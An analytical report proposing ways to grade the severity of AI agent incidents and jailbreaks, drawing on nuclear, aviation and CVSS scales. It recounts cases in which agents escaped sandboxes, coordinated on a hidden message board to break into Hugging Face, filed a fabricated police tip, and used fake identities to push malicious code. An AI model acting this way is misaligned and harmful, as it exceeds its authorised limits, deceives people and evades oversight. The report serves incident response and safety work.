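The copies won't all act alike, because the files differ from shop to shop and the model's output is partly random. So 300 simultaneous overdoses might not be a credible outcome of a behaviour that appears in one run in 1,000, but they would be credible for a fault in the approval system, which handles the same request the same way every time. The engineer can often tell on the first day which kind of problem she has.

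The advantage of identical copies is that a repair can reach all of them within minutes, while an airline may need months to replace a part across its fleet. But because the repair changes every copy at once, a bad one will fail everywhere.

### Attackers and updates

A past record is less useful for a software filter than for a safety valve, because attackers look for the filter's weak points. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the attacks in a test. An attacker who tries 300 different phrasings, each with a 1% chance of working, has about a 95% chance of finding one that gets through. She can then reuse and share that phrasing, and the filter may miss it nearly every time. The 99% is a fair summary of the test but a poor guide to how many attacks the filter will block the following week.

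An attacker can also defeat several safeguards with one discovery. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which inputs designed to fool one model also fooled others to the extent that the models shared structure. β is therefore higher against a determined attacker than against ordinary users, because the attacker searches for inputs that get past every safeguard.

The older methods were not designed for deliberate attacks. The IAEA manual excludes security-related events and malicious acts from the nuclear scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent layers of defence for general-purpose AI, but warns that such methods are unlikely to be enough on their own because they focus on preventing accidents. A company could keep two reliability figures for each safeguard, one for accidents and one for attacks. When the grader doesn't know whether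 there was an attacker, it is safer to use the worse figure.

Even without attackers, evidence that a safeguard is reliable soon goes out of date. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard meets the nuclear manual's one-in-a-hundred standard, the vendor would need about 300 tests in a row without a failure. A computer can run that many overnight without damaging any physical equipment. But the result applies only to one version of the model, with one set of instructions and tools. The vendor has to run the tests again after an update, which is easy to forget when the update only seemed to change the agent's tone.

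A grader should therefore write down which version each reliability figure came from. If the figure is for an older version, she should treat the safeguard as unproven, like an assumed barrier in the European aviation scheme.

Published weights are a harder case because anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. Users can train the model further to remove its refusals, and the developer's filters, monitors and off switch don't cover their copies. Nobody can recall those copies the way an aviation authority can ground a fleet of aircraft. The grader should therefore count only safeguards that users can't remove. Some may exist outside the model, such as the checks a laboratory supplier makes before it ships a dangerous chemical, but the developer often has none of its own left. The same weakness can therefore deserve a higher grade in a downloadable model than in one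 that runs only on the developer's servers.

### Ten times as severe as what?

An AI severity scale can use levels meant to be ten times apart, like those of the nuclear scale, only if the levels are based on a quantity that can be multiplied.

Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, objects that the nuclear scale puts both Chernobyl and Fukushima at level 7, its highest, although Chernobyl was clearly more severe. In 2011, he proposed replacing it with a scale that resembles earthquake magnitudes, with decimals and no highest level. The score is the logarithm of the amount of radioactivity released into the air, after converting each substance to an equivalent amount of iodine-131. Chernobyl scores 8.0 and Fukushima 7.5, so by this measure Chernobyl released about three times as much.

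Basing a scale on a measurable quantity makes it precise, but that quantity may not be what people care about. The replacement scores Three Mile Island at 7.9, almost the same as Chernobyl, though the accident is only a level 5 on the nuclear scale. Smythe partly explains this by noting that the size of a release doesn't determine how much harm it does, just as a strong earthquake far from any town may do little damage. He also believes that the US authorities suppressed evidence of illness around the plant, which is a far more contentious claim.

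AI has no common unit, like iodine-131 for radioactive releases, that could measure a stolen login, a deceptive log entry and a set of instructions for making a toxin on the same scale. A grader can count deaths or dollars, and a scale based on those counts can have levels that are ten or a hundred times apart. But if a company says its level 3 is ten times as severe as its level 2, readers should ask what it measured.

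Counting safeguards doesn't provide the missing unit of severity. On the nuclear scale, losing one layer of safeguards usually raises the rating by one level, which should mean a tenfold increase in severity. But if each layer fails at most once in 100 times, losing one makes an accident at least 100 times more likely. The nuclear ratings therefore only rank events, and an AI developer's ratings would too, which is a reason not to average them or add them up over a year.

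### Scoring software flaws to one decimal place

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used severity scale in computer security, gives each flaw in a program a base score from 0.0 to 10.0. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. Some severity scales for jailbreaks borrow the design of CVSS.

In version 3.1, the analyst answers eight questions to get the base score. Five are about the attack:

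- Where does the attacker have to be: anywhere on a network, nearby on the same network, logged in to the machine, or physically next to it?
- Does the attack depend on conditions that the attacker can't control?
- What access does the attacker need beforehand?
- Does another person have to do something, such as click on a link?
- Can the damage spread beyond the security limits of the faulty component? (This question is called "Scope".)

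The other three are about how badly the attack would affect the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into the score. The analyst doesn't need to know why the programmer made the mistake, which makes CVSS attractive for anyone who has to grade before the cause is known. Optional scores adjust the result for changes over time and for the user's own systems. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, stresses that the score measures severity and not risk.

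Different analysts should give the same flaw the same score, but they often don't. In a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, 38% of assessments gave a different severity level from the one in the US government's database of software flaws. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues tested 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for six and a half years on average. Each participant scored four of eight flaws.

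On Scope, about 60% of participants gave one answer and 40% the other for every flaw that the researchers examined. On a measure of agreement that runs up to 1 for perfect agreement, the results were all below 0.1. One participant compared asking ten people about Scope to "10 coin tosses". (FIRST dropped this question from version 4.0, which came out later.)

A single answer can change the severity level. One of the flaws let an attacker plant harmful code on a website, where it would run in the browser of anyone who visited the page. The official answer is that this attack requires another person to do something, because somebody has to visit the page. Fifty-eight percent of participants gave that answer, and many of the others thought an ordinary visit shouldn't count. With typical answers to the other seven questions, the formula gives such a flaw 6.1 (medium) if another person has to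 act and 7.2 (high) if not.

Participants' own scores also changed over time. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their flaws, mixed in with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% gave at least one of the repeated flaws a different severity level. Depending on the flaw, between about a third and just over half of the levels changed.

The study probably overstates everyday disagreement. Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked questions and flaws that experts had found troublesome, and participants scored alone, whereas at work a colleague often reviews the score. The participants were also less well trained than their experience suggests. Only 11 of the 196 had taken FIRST's course on version 3.1, and around 30% had never read the official documents. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the documents while scoring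 did better. This is encouraging for a company writing its own scale, because putting the rules on the form is much easier than finding graders with ten years' experience.

Better rules wouldn't fix the formula. For confidentiality, "none", "low" and "high" are only ranks. The formula replaces them with 0, 0.22 and 0.56, and so treats a high impact as about two and a half times a low one. Then it multiplies and adds these numbers with others of the same kind. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2018 critique by Spring and colleagues, who pointed out that nobody has justified the formula with evidence or theory. The decimal place makes the result look like a measurement, even when it only reflects a judgement the analyst has already made. One participant in the study, for example, thought a flaw deserved a low score and chose a false answer about the attacker's location to get it.

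Spring and colleagues also developed an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree. The analyst answers a few questions, such as whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, and each path through the tree ends in a decision about how urgently to act. Because there is no score, nobody has to decide how many points an answer is worth. Analysts can still disagree about the answers, but they can see where they disagree and whether the disagreement changes the decision.

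### Adapting the methods

The most direct way to check whether the safeguards fail independently is to test them together. The vendor could send the same 10,000 harmful requests through both of its filters and count how many get past both. About 25 would suggest that the misses are unrelated, while about 116 would suggest that a fifth of them are shared. The vendor can measure this without knowing why the filters share a weakness. The testers should also attack both filters at once, because a test set of attacks that previously beat the input filter could miss the phrasing that beats both.

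A monitor from a different model family is useful, but the studies of shared mistakes suggest that it solves only part of the problem. A safeguard that isn't a language model may help more. Suppose the vendor replaces its output filter with a crude list of forbidden actions that misses 15% of harmful cases, three times as many as before, but whose misses are independent of the input filter's. Together they would miss 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75% of harmful cases, compared with 1.16% for the two sophisticated filters. Dung and Mai make the same point about research, where a technique that fails more often can be more useful if it fails in different situations. The pharmacy robot's dose limit is a good safeguard for this reason, since no wording in a draft can make the robot dispense ten times the dose.

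The grade should account for safeguards that have something in common and haven't been tested together. The nuclear manual adds a level for a common cause, which works in a power station because shared weaknesses are rarely found there. In AI systems they are so common that a company might raise nearly every grade, which would make the extra level uninformative. It seems better to count safeguards from one model family as a single layer unless a joint test has shown that they fail independently.

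Disagreement between graders is a good reason to have few levels and to tie each one to an immediate action. The pharmacy chain could use these:

| Level | Action tonight |
|---|---|
| 1 | Record the event and look at it on Monday |
| 2 | Stop the agent in that shop |
| 3 | Stop the agents in all 300 shops and call the chief pharmacist |
| 4 | Stop the dispensing robots as well |

Two engineers who would have argued over a score of 6.1 or 7.2 now only have to decide whether the other 299 agents can safely keep running. If they can't agree by midnight, they can choose the higher level and lower it in the morning. These actions only contain the danger, so the chain can still repair its label printers first.

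A scale with few levels also gives quite different events the same grade. For example, the draft second edition of IEC 62304 replaces the three classes with two levels and combines the old classes B and C in the upper one, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). A program that could bruise a patient would be at the same level as one that could kill. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that a German committee was discussing whether manufacturers could bring back something like the old distinction within the upper level. An earlier committee draft drew almost 1,500 comments, and the institute doesn't expect the new edition before 2029.

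## Grading an incident caused by an AI agent

A scale of four levels, each with an action attached, doesn't tell the grader how to get from an alert to a level. For an incident caused by an AI agent, she can work through six steps:

1. Write down what the operator allowed the agent to do.
2. State the credible worst outcome.
3. List the safeguards that the event called on, or would have called on if they had been in place.
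4. Mark each one as held, failed, absent or untested.
5. Set aside luck.
6. Assign a provisional grade and note which facts would change it.

People who know that an event hurt nobody tend to remember the rules as looser and the danger as smaller than they were, so it helps to write down the first two answers before anyone discusses the outcome.

### Permission, reach and luck

For the first step, the pharmacy engineer copies the agent's instructions, accounts and network settings as they stood on Saturday night. The agent's access to the folder with the pharmacist's login did not give it permission to approve drafts, which the chain had never allowed it to do. In a test of hacking skill, this step resolves much of the case, because the agent is supposed to break into computers inside the test environment, and doing so anywhere else is an incident.

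An agent's intentions don't affect the severity grade. Anthropic asked one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to fill in a form but stop before the final submission. According to Search Engine Journal, the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Those submissions still went past the limit Anthropic had set.

Often the instructions don't mention what the agent did. The grader can then ask whether the operator would have allowed it if asked beforehand. If the answer is plainly no, she should treat the act as out of bounds and mark the missing instruction as an absent safeguard. If reasonable people could disagree, she should write that on the form, because otherwise she will decide the question by the outcome.

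In the second step, the agent's reach takes the place of the radioactive material in a nuclear facility. Reach means the accounts, systems and money the agent could use when something stopped it, and the time it would have had before anyone noticed. The engineer can check whether the pharmacist's login works in other shops. If it works in only one, the agent could have approved at most that night's 200 drafts.

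A grader who considered only what an agent could reach would rate almost every incident as a catastrophe, because an agent on the internet can in principle reach anything. The grader should be able to describe the path to the worst outcome in two or three sentences, and each step should be something the agent has already done or something its access plainly allows.

A safeguard held if the event reached it and it worked, and failed if the event got past it. It was absent if it would normally apply but was off, which is common in tests because developers remove safeguards to measure what a model can do. It was untested if the event never reached it, or if nobody knows whether it did. A safeguard counts as remaining only if it held, or if it was untested and somebody has since checked it on the same version of the system.

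Luck is anything that limited the harm but that nobody had arranged or could rely on next time. For example, eleven of Saturday's drafts happened to be right. A harmless motive also counts as luck here, because the grader rarely knows the motive and the agent may not have the same one in the next run.

For the last step, a company could use a table like this one, which is an illustration and not an established standard:

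| Credible worst outcome | Two or more safeguards left | One left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited: people can put it right within days | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious: lasting harm to a person or to one organisation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Grave: deaths, or harm to many organisations | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Harm that has already happened goes in the last column. The Saturday night incident is level 3, because the worst possible outcome was a death and the dose limit was the only safeguard left. The grade would fall to 2 if the engineer found a second, independent check. It would rise to 4 if the robot had no limit on file for some dangerous drugs.

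A developer that tests its own agents would need to respond differently than a pharmacy would. At level 1 it might record the event for review on Monday, and at level 2 it might stop that run. At level 3 it would stop every run of that test and call the head of security, and at level 4 it would stop all work in which the model can use tools.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI allowed the agent to attack the target in its exercise, but not to use the internet or communicate with other agents.

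Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt worked on an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

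The credible worst outcome is grave because altered code could have reached production and the damage could have spread to Hugging Face's users, including the many organisations that download models from it. The agents had already taken most of the steps needed for this. They had modified one of Hugging Face's private repositories and proposed a change to the code there, though nobody merged it.

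| Safeguard | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network restrictions | Failed | Agents reached the internet on 8 July, a day after testing resumed |
| Filters against dangerous hacking, and the instructions used in public products | Absent | The test ran without them; OpenAI leaves such filters off to measure a model's full ability |
| Monitor that reads the models' written reasoning | Absent | OpenAI had not extended it to these tests |
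| Security alerts | Held, but the response failed | Alerts in June and early July did not end the testing for good |
| Hugging Face's defences | Failed, then held in part | Agents got into production systems; the company later detected the intrusion and replaced at least two stolen credentials |

On 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, the table above would have rated the incident level 4. OpenAI's response roughly matched that level. It stopped the ExploitGym runs, shut down the reported workloads of the main model's family by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of that model on 25 July. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a "major warning shot", and OpenAI uses the same metaphor.

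OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, for its investigation, the company used hindsight to improve its monitoring of exactly these behaviours. If the current monitor includes those improvements, it was partly tested on behaviour it had been adjusted to catch, which makes the result weaker evidence that it works. A grader should record the monitor as untested until someone tries it on a different kind of misbehaviour.

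The level 4 grade came too late to prevent anything. A grade would have been far more useful on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, which were using the package service that supplied software to the sandboxes to pass messages to each other and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

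Using the six steps, those responders would probably have graded the incident level 3. The agents had exceeded their limits on communication and network use. They were skilled at hacking, so a serious break-in at another company was a credible outcome. The communication limit had failed, the filters and the reasoning monitor were absent, and nobody had checked whether the control on outgoing traffic still worked. With no safeguard left to count, the action would have been to stop every ExploitGym run.

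This is easier to see in hindsight, but the responders would only have needed to refuse to count a control that nobody had checked, not to know why the agents were exchanging messages. Agents had got round that control a month earlier. In late May, an internal team had seen signs of both the message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders of the July response did not grasp their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

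Another chance came on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, the agents got back on the internet by a different route. A repaired safeguard is untested until somebody attacks it, so the rebuild alone would not have justified lowering the grade.

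### When an agent stops by itself

Some agents that found the message board refused to take part. In its reasoning, one called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Should a grader count these refusals as a safeguard that held?

There is a case for counting a model's refusal as a safeguard when grading an incident. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal can prevent a break-in. If the grade ignores refusals, a company gets no credit for training its models to stop, which OpenAI says it is now doing for broken and impossible tasks.

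The same incident shows why such a refusal is unreliable. One agent paused after recognising that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if it had received permission. Other agents took destructive actions to stop a transfer of private data. These actions may have been well-meant, but nobody had authorised them either, so even an agent's attempt to prevent harm can be a further incident.

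Having many agents makes this worse. Suppose each of 1,200 agents refuses 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.99^1,200, or about six in a million. If each refuses 99.9% of the time, the chance is still only about 30%. An agent that goes ahead can also post what it finds for the others to use.

The medical software rule, which assumes that the software fails, therefore seems right for agents too. The grader should record an agent's refusal, because it will interest whoever looks for the cause, but she should not count it among the remaining safeguards. If the pharmacy agent had opened the folder, read the login and then decided not to use it, she should not lower the grade. The developer can instead count the refusal in an estimate of how often its agents misbehave. A hard limit that ends the run whenever an agent tries to use a stranger's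 login does count as a safeguard, because it works whatever the agent decides.

### Twenty visa forms and a false tip

The cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 did much less damage. They probably included the 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in one batch in August. Hoefer treats these as the case in Anthropic's report where a model submitted a real government form instead of its practice copy. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) points out that Anthropic didn't name the agency in that case, so the match isn't confirmed.

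If it is the same case, the operator had clearly limited the model to the practice copy, but that instruction failed. Nothing blocked the model's access to the live internet, because Anthropic had until then blocked it only in its hacking tests and some other high-risk ones. No monitor caught the submissions in time. The State Department's own process did stop the 20 applications, which went unprocessed because they were all incomplete, a spokesman told Bloomberg in a story carried by NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

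The department's refusal to process incomplete forms is a safeguard, but it was luck that the model left all 20 incomplete. A complete form would still have needed a consular officer's approval, so the credible worst outcome is some wasted work, which is limited. The grade would need to be reconsidered if any of the forms carried a real person's details, since a false record could count against that person later.

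Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the false tip on 18 July while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model filled in the form to say that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

Anthropic had barred the model from logging in anywhere, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive. But the company acknowledges in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The grader doesn't have to decide whether a fabricated statement to the police counts as destructive and so broke a rule. Anyone at Anthropic would have said no if asked beforehand whether the model was allowed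 to send made-up evidence to homicide detectives, so the act was out of bounds even without a specific instruction against it.

A police spam filter caught the tip before it reached the unit that vets such information. The tip described no suspect and gave no contact details, so the most credible bad outcome is that a detective loses a few hours on it, which is again limited. The vetting unit is untested, and although it would probably have discarded the tip, nobody outside the department can check that.

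Another case from the same report drew far less attention but arguably deserves a higher grade. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server, and used it to run commands there and finish the calculation. The model could also have accessed anything else those commands could reach, perhaps including other people's research data, and apparently it went no further only because its goal was narrow. On the table above, this is a level 3, a serious outcome with no safeguards left. It would be a level 2 if the university had limited what such commands could access.

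Anthropic considers all of these cases much less severe than the intrusions it disclosed in July and September. It has since cut off live internet access in all internal evaluations and added measures that detect and block such behaviour. When Anthropic tested these measures on the reported cases, they blocked every one. But it had designed them with those cases in mind, so the result shows little about how well they would block new ones.

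### When an outsider stops it

Somebody else's defences stopped both the visa forms and the tip. A more alarming case of the same kind occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran 122 attempts at hacking exercises with several models that had live internet access. In ten of those attempts, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst one, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can use or propose changes to. It created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer spotted that it was malicious and refused.

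There is a case for letting the maintainer's refusal lower the grade, since reviewers exist partly to reject bad code, just as a dose limit exists to reject bad doses. If the grader ignored the review, code that a maintainer rejected would get the same grade as code that thousands of people had installed, and the grade would not reflect how close the event came to disaster.

On the other hand, the institute didn't choose this maintainer and couldn't test how reliable the review was. An agent that fails with one project can try another, whose maintainer may be tired or new to the job. Counting outsiders' defences also lets an operator benefit from work it neither does nor pays for. Sometimes nobody knows why the defence worked. Philadelphia officials didn't explain why their filter treated the tip as spam. If it reacted to the blank contact fields, a slightly more thorough model would have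 filled them in and got through.

A reasonable compromise is to count outside defences as one layer at most, and only if they exist to stop this sort of event and the grader can say why they worked. The maintainer's review meets that test, but the spam filter doesn't until somebody explains why it worked. It is also useful to set a minimum grade of 2 when none of the operator's own safeguards stopped the agent, because the operator can then prevent the next attempt only by stopping the agent, which it does at level 2.

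Under these rules, the visa applications and the tip are both level 2. The applications would otherwise have been level 1, because the State Department's process worked.

The attack on the open-source project is harder to grade. OpenAI's filters against dangerous hacking were off for the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that outside testers of hacking skill use models with reduced safeguards so that they can measure what the models can do. Internet access was not blocked either. The institute's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, which suggests that no monitor stopped it promptly. That leaves the maintainer's review as the only safeguard to count. The grade is 3 if many organisations use the project, because the worst outcome was then grave, and 2 if only a few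 hobbyists do, because it was then probably serious at most. A grader could check this within minutes by looking up how often people download the project.

It would have taken her much longer to find out whether the model understood that it was dealing with real people, and the institute itself is uncertain. The incident can be graded without an answer, because the maintainer faced the same code and the same pressure either way.

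The institute knows of no real-world harm but is treating the matter as "a serious security incident", the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. That response fits a level 3 grade better than the bottom grade a harm scale would give. The actions should get a single grade because they came from the same tests in the same conditions. Grading them separately would make the attempted attack just one entry among 19.

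OpenAI found stolen credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in its response to the July attack, and the two companies realised that they were investigating the same event. Willison (2026), the programmer quoted above, calls this his favourite detail of the story in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. A grader has reason to contact the victim early, because the victim may know more about the incident than the company whose agents caused it.

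### Late detection, and the argument over the tip

Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Many people would feel that such a delay makes an incident more serious, so the grader has to decide whether it should raise the grade.

One reason to raise the grade is that an agent can do more while nobody is watching it. At OpenAI, six days passed between the end of the Hugging Face intrusion and the alert that led staff to their own agents. In that time the agents turned to OpenAI's internal systems, and on 19 July agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Another reason is that companies typically keep logs for only 90 days, according to TechRadar, so an outside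 organization that first hears of an event on day 81, as the police did, has nine days left to check its own records.

But raising the grade because an incident was found late can count one failure twice, since the grader has already marked the monitor as failed or absent. It also discourages companies from searching for old incidents, because each one they found would get a higher grade for its age. Anthropic, for example, says it found most of its October cases through a review of old transcripts that began in July.

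Late discovery should probably change the grade only if it changes the event being graded. The grader asks what the agent could still do until somebody stopped it, and includes that in the credible worst outcome. Anthropic stopped the automated process behind the tip only when it discovered the submission, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. So the event to grade is potentially ten weeks of made-up tasks on random web pages rather than one tip. If a search of the transcripts shows that the process sent nothing else of the kind, the grade stays at 2. If the process also sent the police a false statement about a real, identifiable person, the worst outcome becomes serious and the grade rises to 3.

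Sources disagree about the year of the August visa applications. PJ Media puts them in 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* and Hoefer put both batches in 2026. Anthropic discovered its government cases in late September 2026, so the August applications had gone unnoticed for either about a month or more than a year. If it was more than a year, a grader should ask what else the same test did in that time.

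Anthropic and the police disagree about the tip partly because they are grading different things. Anthropic's report says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. As a statement about harm, this is well supported, because no investigator saw the tip and the police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems or of compromised data.

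The police don't dispute that, but in a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal they insist that a working filter does not reduce "the seriousness of an AI system presenting fabricated information" as a witness's. This is the argument for grading by safeguards, and it comes from the people whose filter was the only safeguard that worked. Their argument is the stronger one, but the tip was too vague and anonymous to make this a grave incident.

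Their complaint about the delay is strong, but it is mainly about Anthropic's conduct, so it belongs outside the severity grade, with the other questions of blame. Most of the delay was in detection. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic, according to PJ Media, first searched for cases as severe as those it had reported in the summer and only then broadened the search to milder ones. That order makes sense for a company with limited time, but it means outsiders wait longest to hear about the incidents that their own defences had contained.

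The nine days after the discovery are harder to excuse. Anthropic needed time to check the transcript, but the police could have searched their own records for similar messages in the meantime. An operator should tell an affected outsider as soon as it knows that its agent touched the outsider's systems, whatever the provisional grade. A low grade often assumes that the outsider's defences held, which only the outsider can confirm.

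### The levels that developers use themselves

In its August report, OpenAI says it is developing a framework of severity-based triggers for escalation. The framework will cover signs such as attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumventing another company's security. It will define which behaviours staff must escalate and the response for each severity level. The report doesn't give the levels.

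OpenAI has parts of what could become a severity scale. For misbehaviour during training, it plans separate thresholds for containing it immediately, correcting it while training continues, and correcting it before the next training run. The most severe alerts from its reasoning monitor, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

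The 30-minute rule is a good one for a grader who doesn't know the cause. Under it, responders would need a reason to let the tests continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop them and found none that seemed good enough. The drawback is that some false alarms will interrupt expensive work, and if that happens every night, staff may learn to dismiss alerts quickly. How well the rule works therefore depends largely on how often the monitor raises false alarms.

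In its public accounts, Anthropic compares incidents with one another. After its cybersecurity incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and reported no further cases "of similar or worse severity". The October cases ranked below those incidents. These comparisons show which events the company considers worse, but not where it would draw the line between a severity level that stops one run and one that stops all runs.

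Neither OpenAI's plan nor Anthropic's comparisons give outsiders severity levels they could apply themselves. That makes it hard to check whether a company grades its own incidents leniently, or to compare a "lower-severity" case at one company with a case at another. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Until companies publish their levels, each will decide privately which incidents are the worst.

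## Grading a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. When someone reports one, there are often no known victims and no running agent to stop, so the grader has to judge what an attacker could do with it. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led to the shutdown of two of Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks, and neither the company nor the US government had an agreed scale for rating the jailbreak's severity.

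### Nineteen days offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have raised the matter with US officials.

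On 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

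Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists for the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also said that other available models could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained.

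David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that nobody can call a jailbreak minor if it enables cyber weapons. He also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls, according to a headline cited in the blog post *Fable 5 is back* (2026). Anthropic told officials that the finding didn't show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, so it may have thought there was nothing to fix.

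Anthropic and Sacks could agree on every fact about the jailbreak and still grade it differently, because Anthropic compared the jailbroken model with other tools, while Sacks looked at what the model had helped somebody do.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while its main product was offline, and the results don't show what else the same technique might have unlocked. On the evening of 12 June, a cautious official could reasonably have wanted to know that before letting the model run. Testers can find out by trying the technique on more dangerous requests, even if they don't know why it works. Those tests could justify stopping the model for a few days, but it is harder to see why they would take nineteen days.

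### A filter that blocks more than it needs to

Fable 5's main safeguards against hacking are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited: work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water plant.
- High-risk dual use: work that security professionals do every day but that looks just like an attack, such as writing exploits.
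- Low-risk dual use: work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.
- Benign: debugging, installing security updates, reading logs and similar work.

The classifiers should block everything in the top two categories. For Fable 5, Anthropic also had them block many requests in the third category, and some harmless ones, to make them more likely to catch the dangerous requests. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin.

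A jailbreak can get past the classifiers and still reach only something that other models do freely. Anthropic classes such jailbreaks as minor, and includes Amazon's finding and every other Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June in this group. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

A grader can quickly test a reported technique by trying it on requests from the prohibited category and seeing whether the classifiers still stop them. If they do, "minor" is a fair provisional grade. If nobody has run this test, she shouldn't count on the safeguards against those requests.

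Anthropic later trained another classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Overreacting to a jailbreak therefore has drawbacks, including for people trying to repair their own software.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. The grader scores a jailbreak on four dimensions:

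- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available.
- Breadth: how many distinct targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak gets the maximum capability gain score of 4 if its output is as good as an expert's or makes experts significantly faster, in an area where misuse would have severe consequences. It scores lower if it helps only beginners or if its output is unreliable. For example, if the model lists 100 supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, an attacker still needs an expert to pick out the three.

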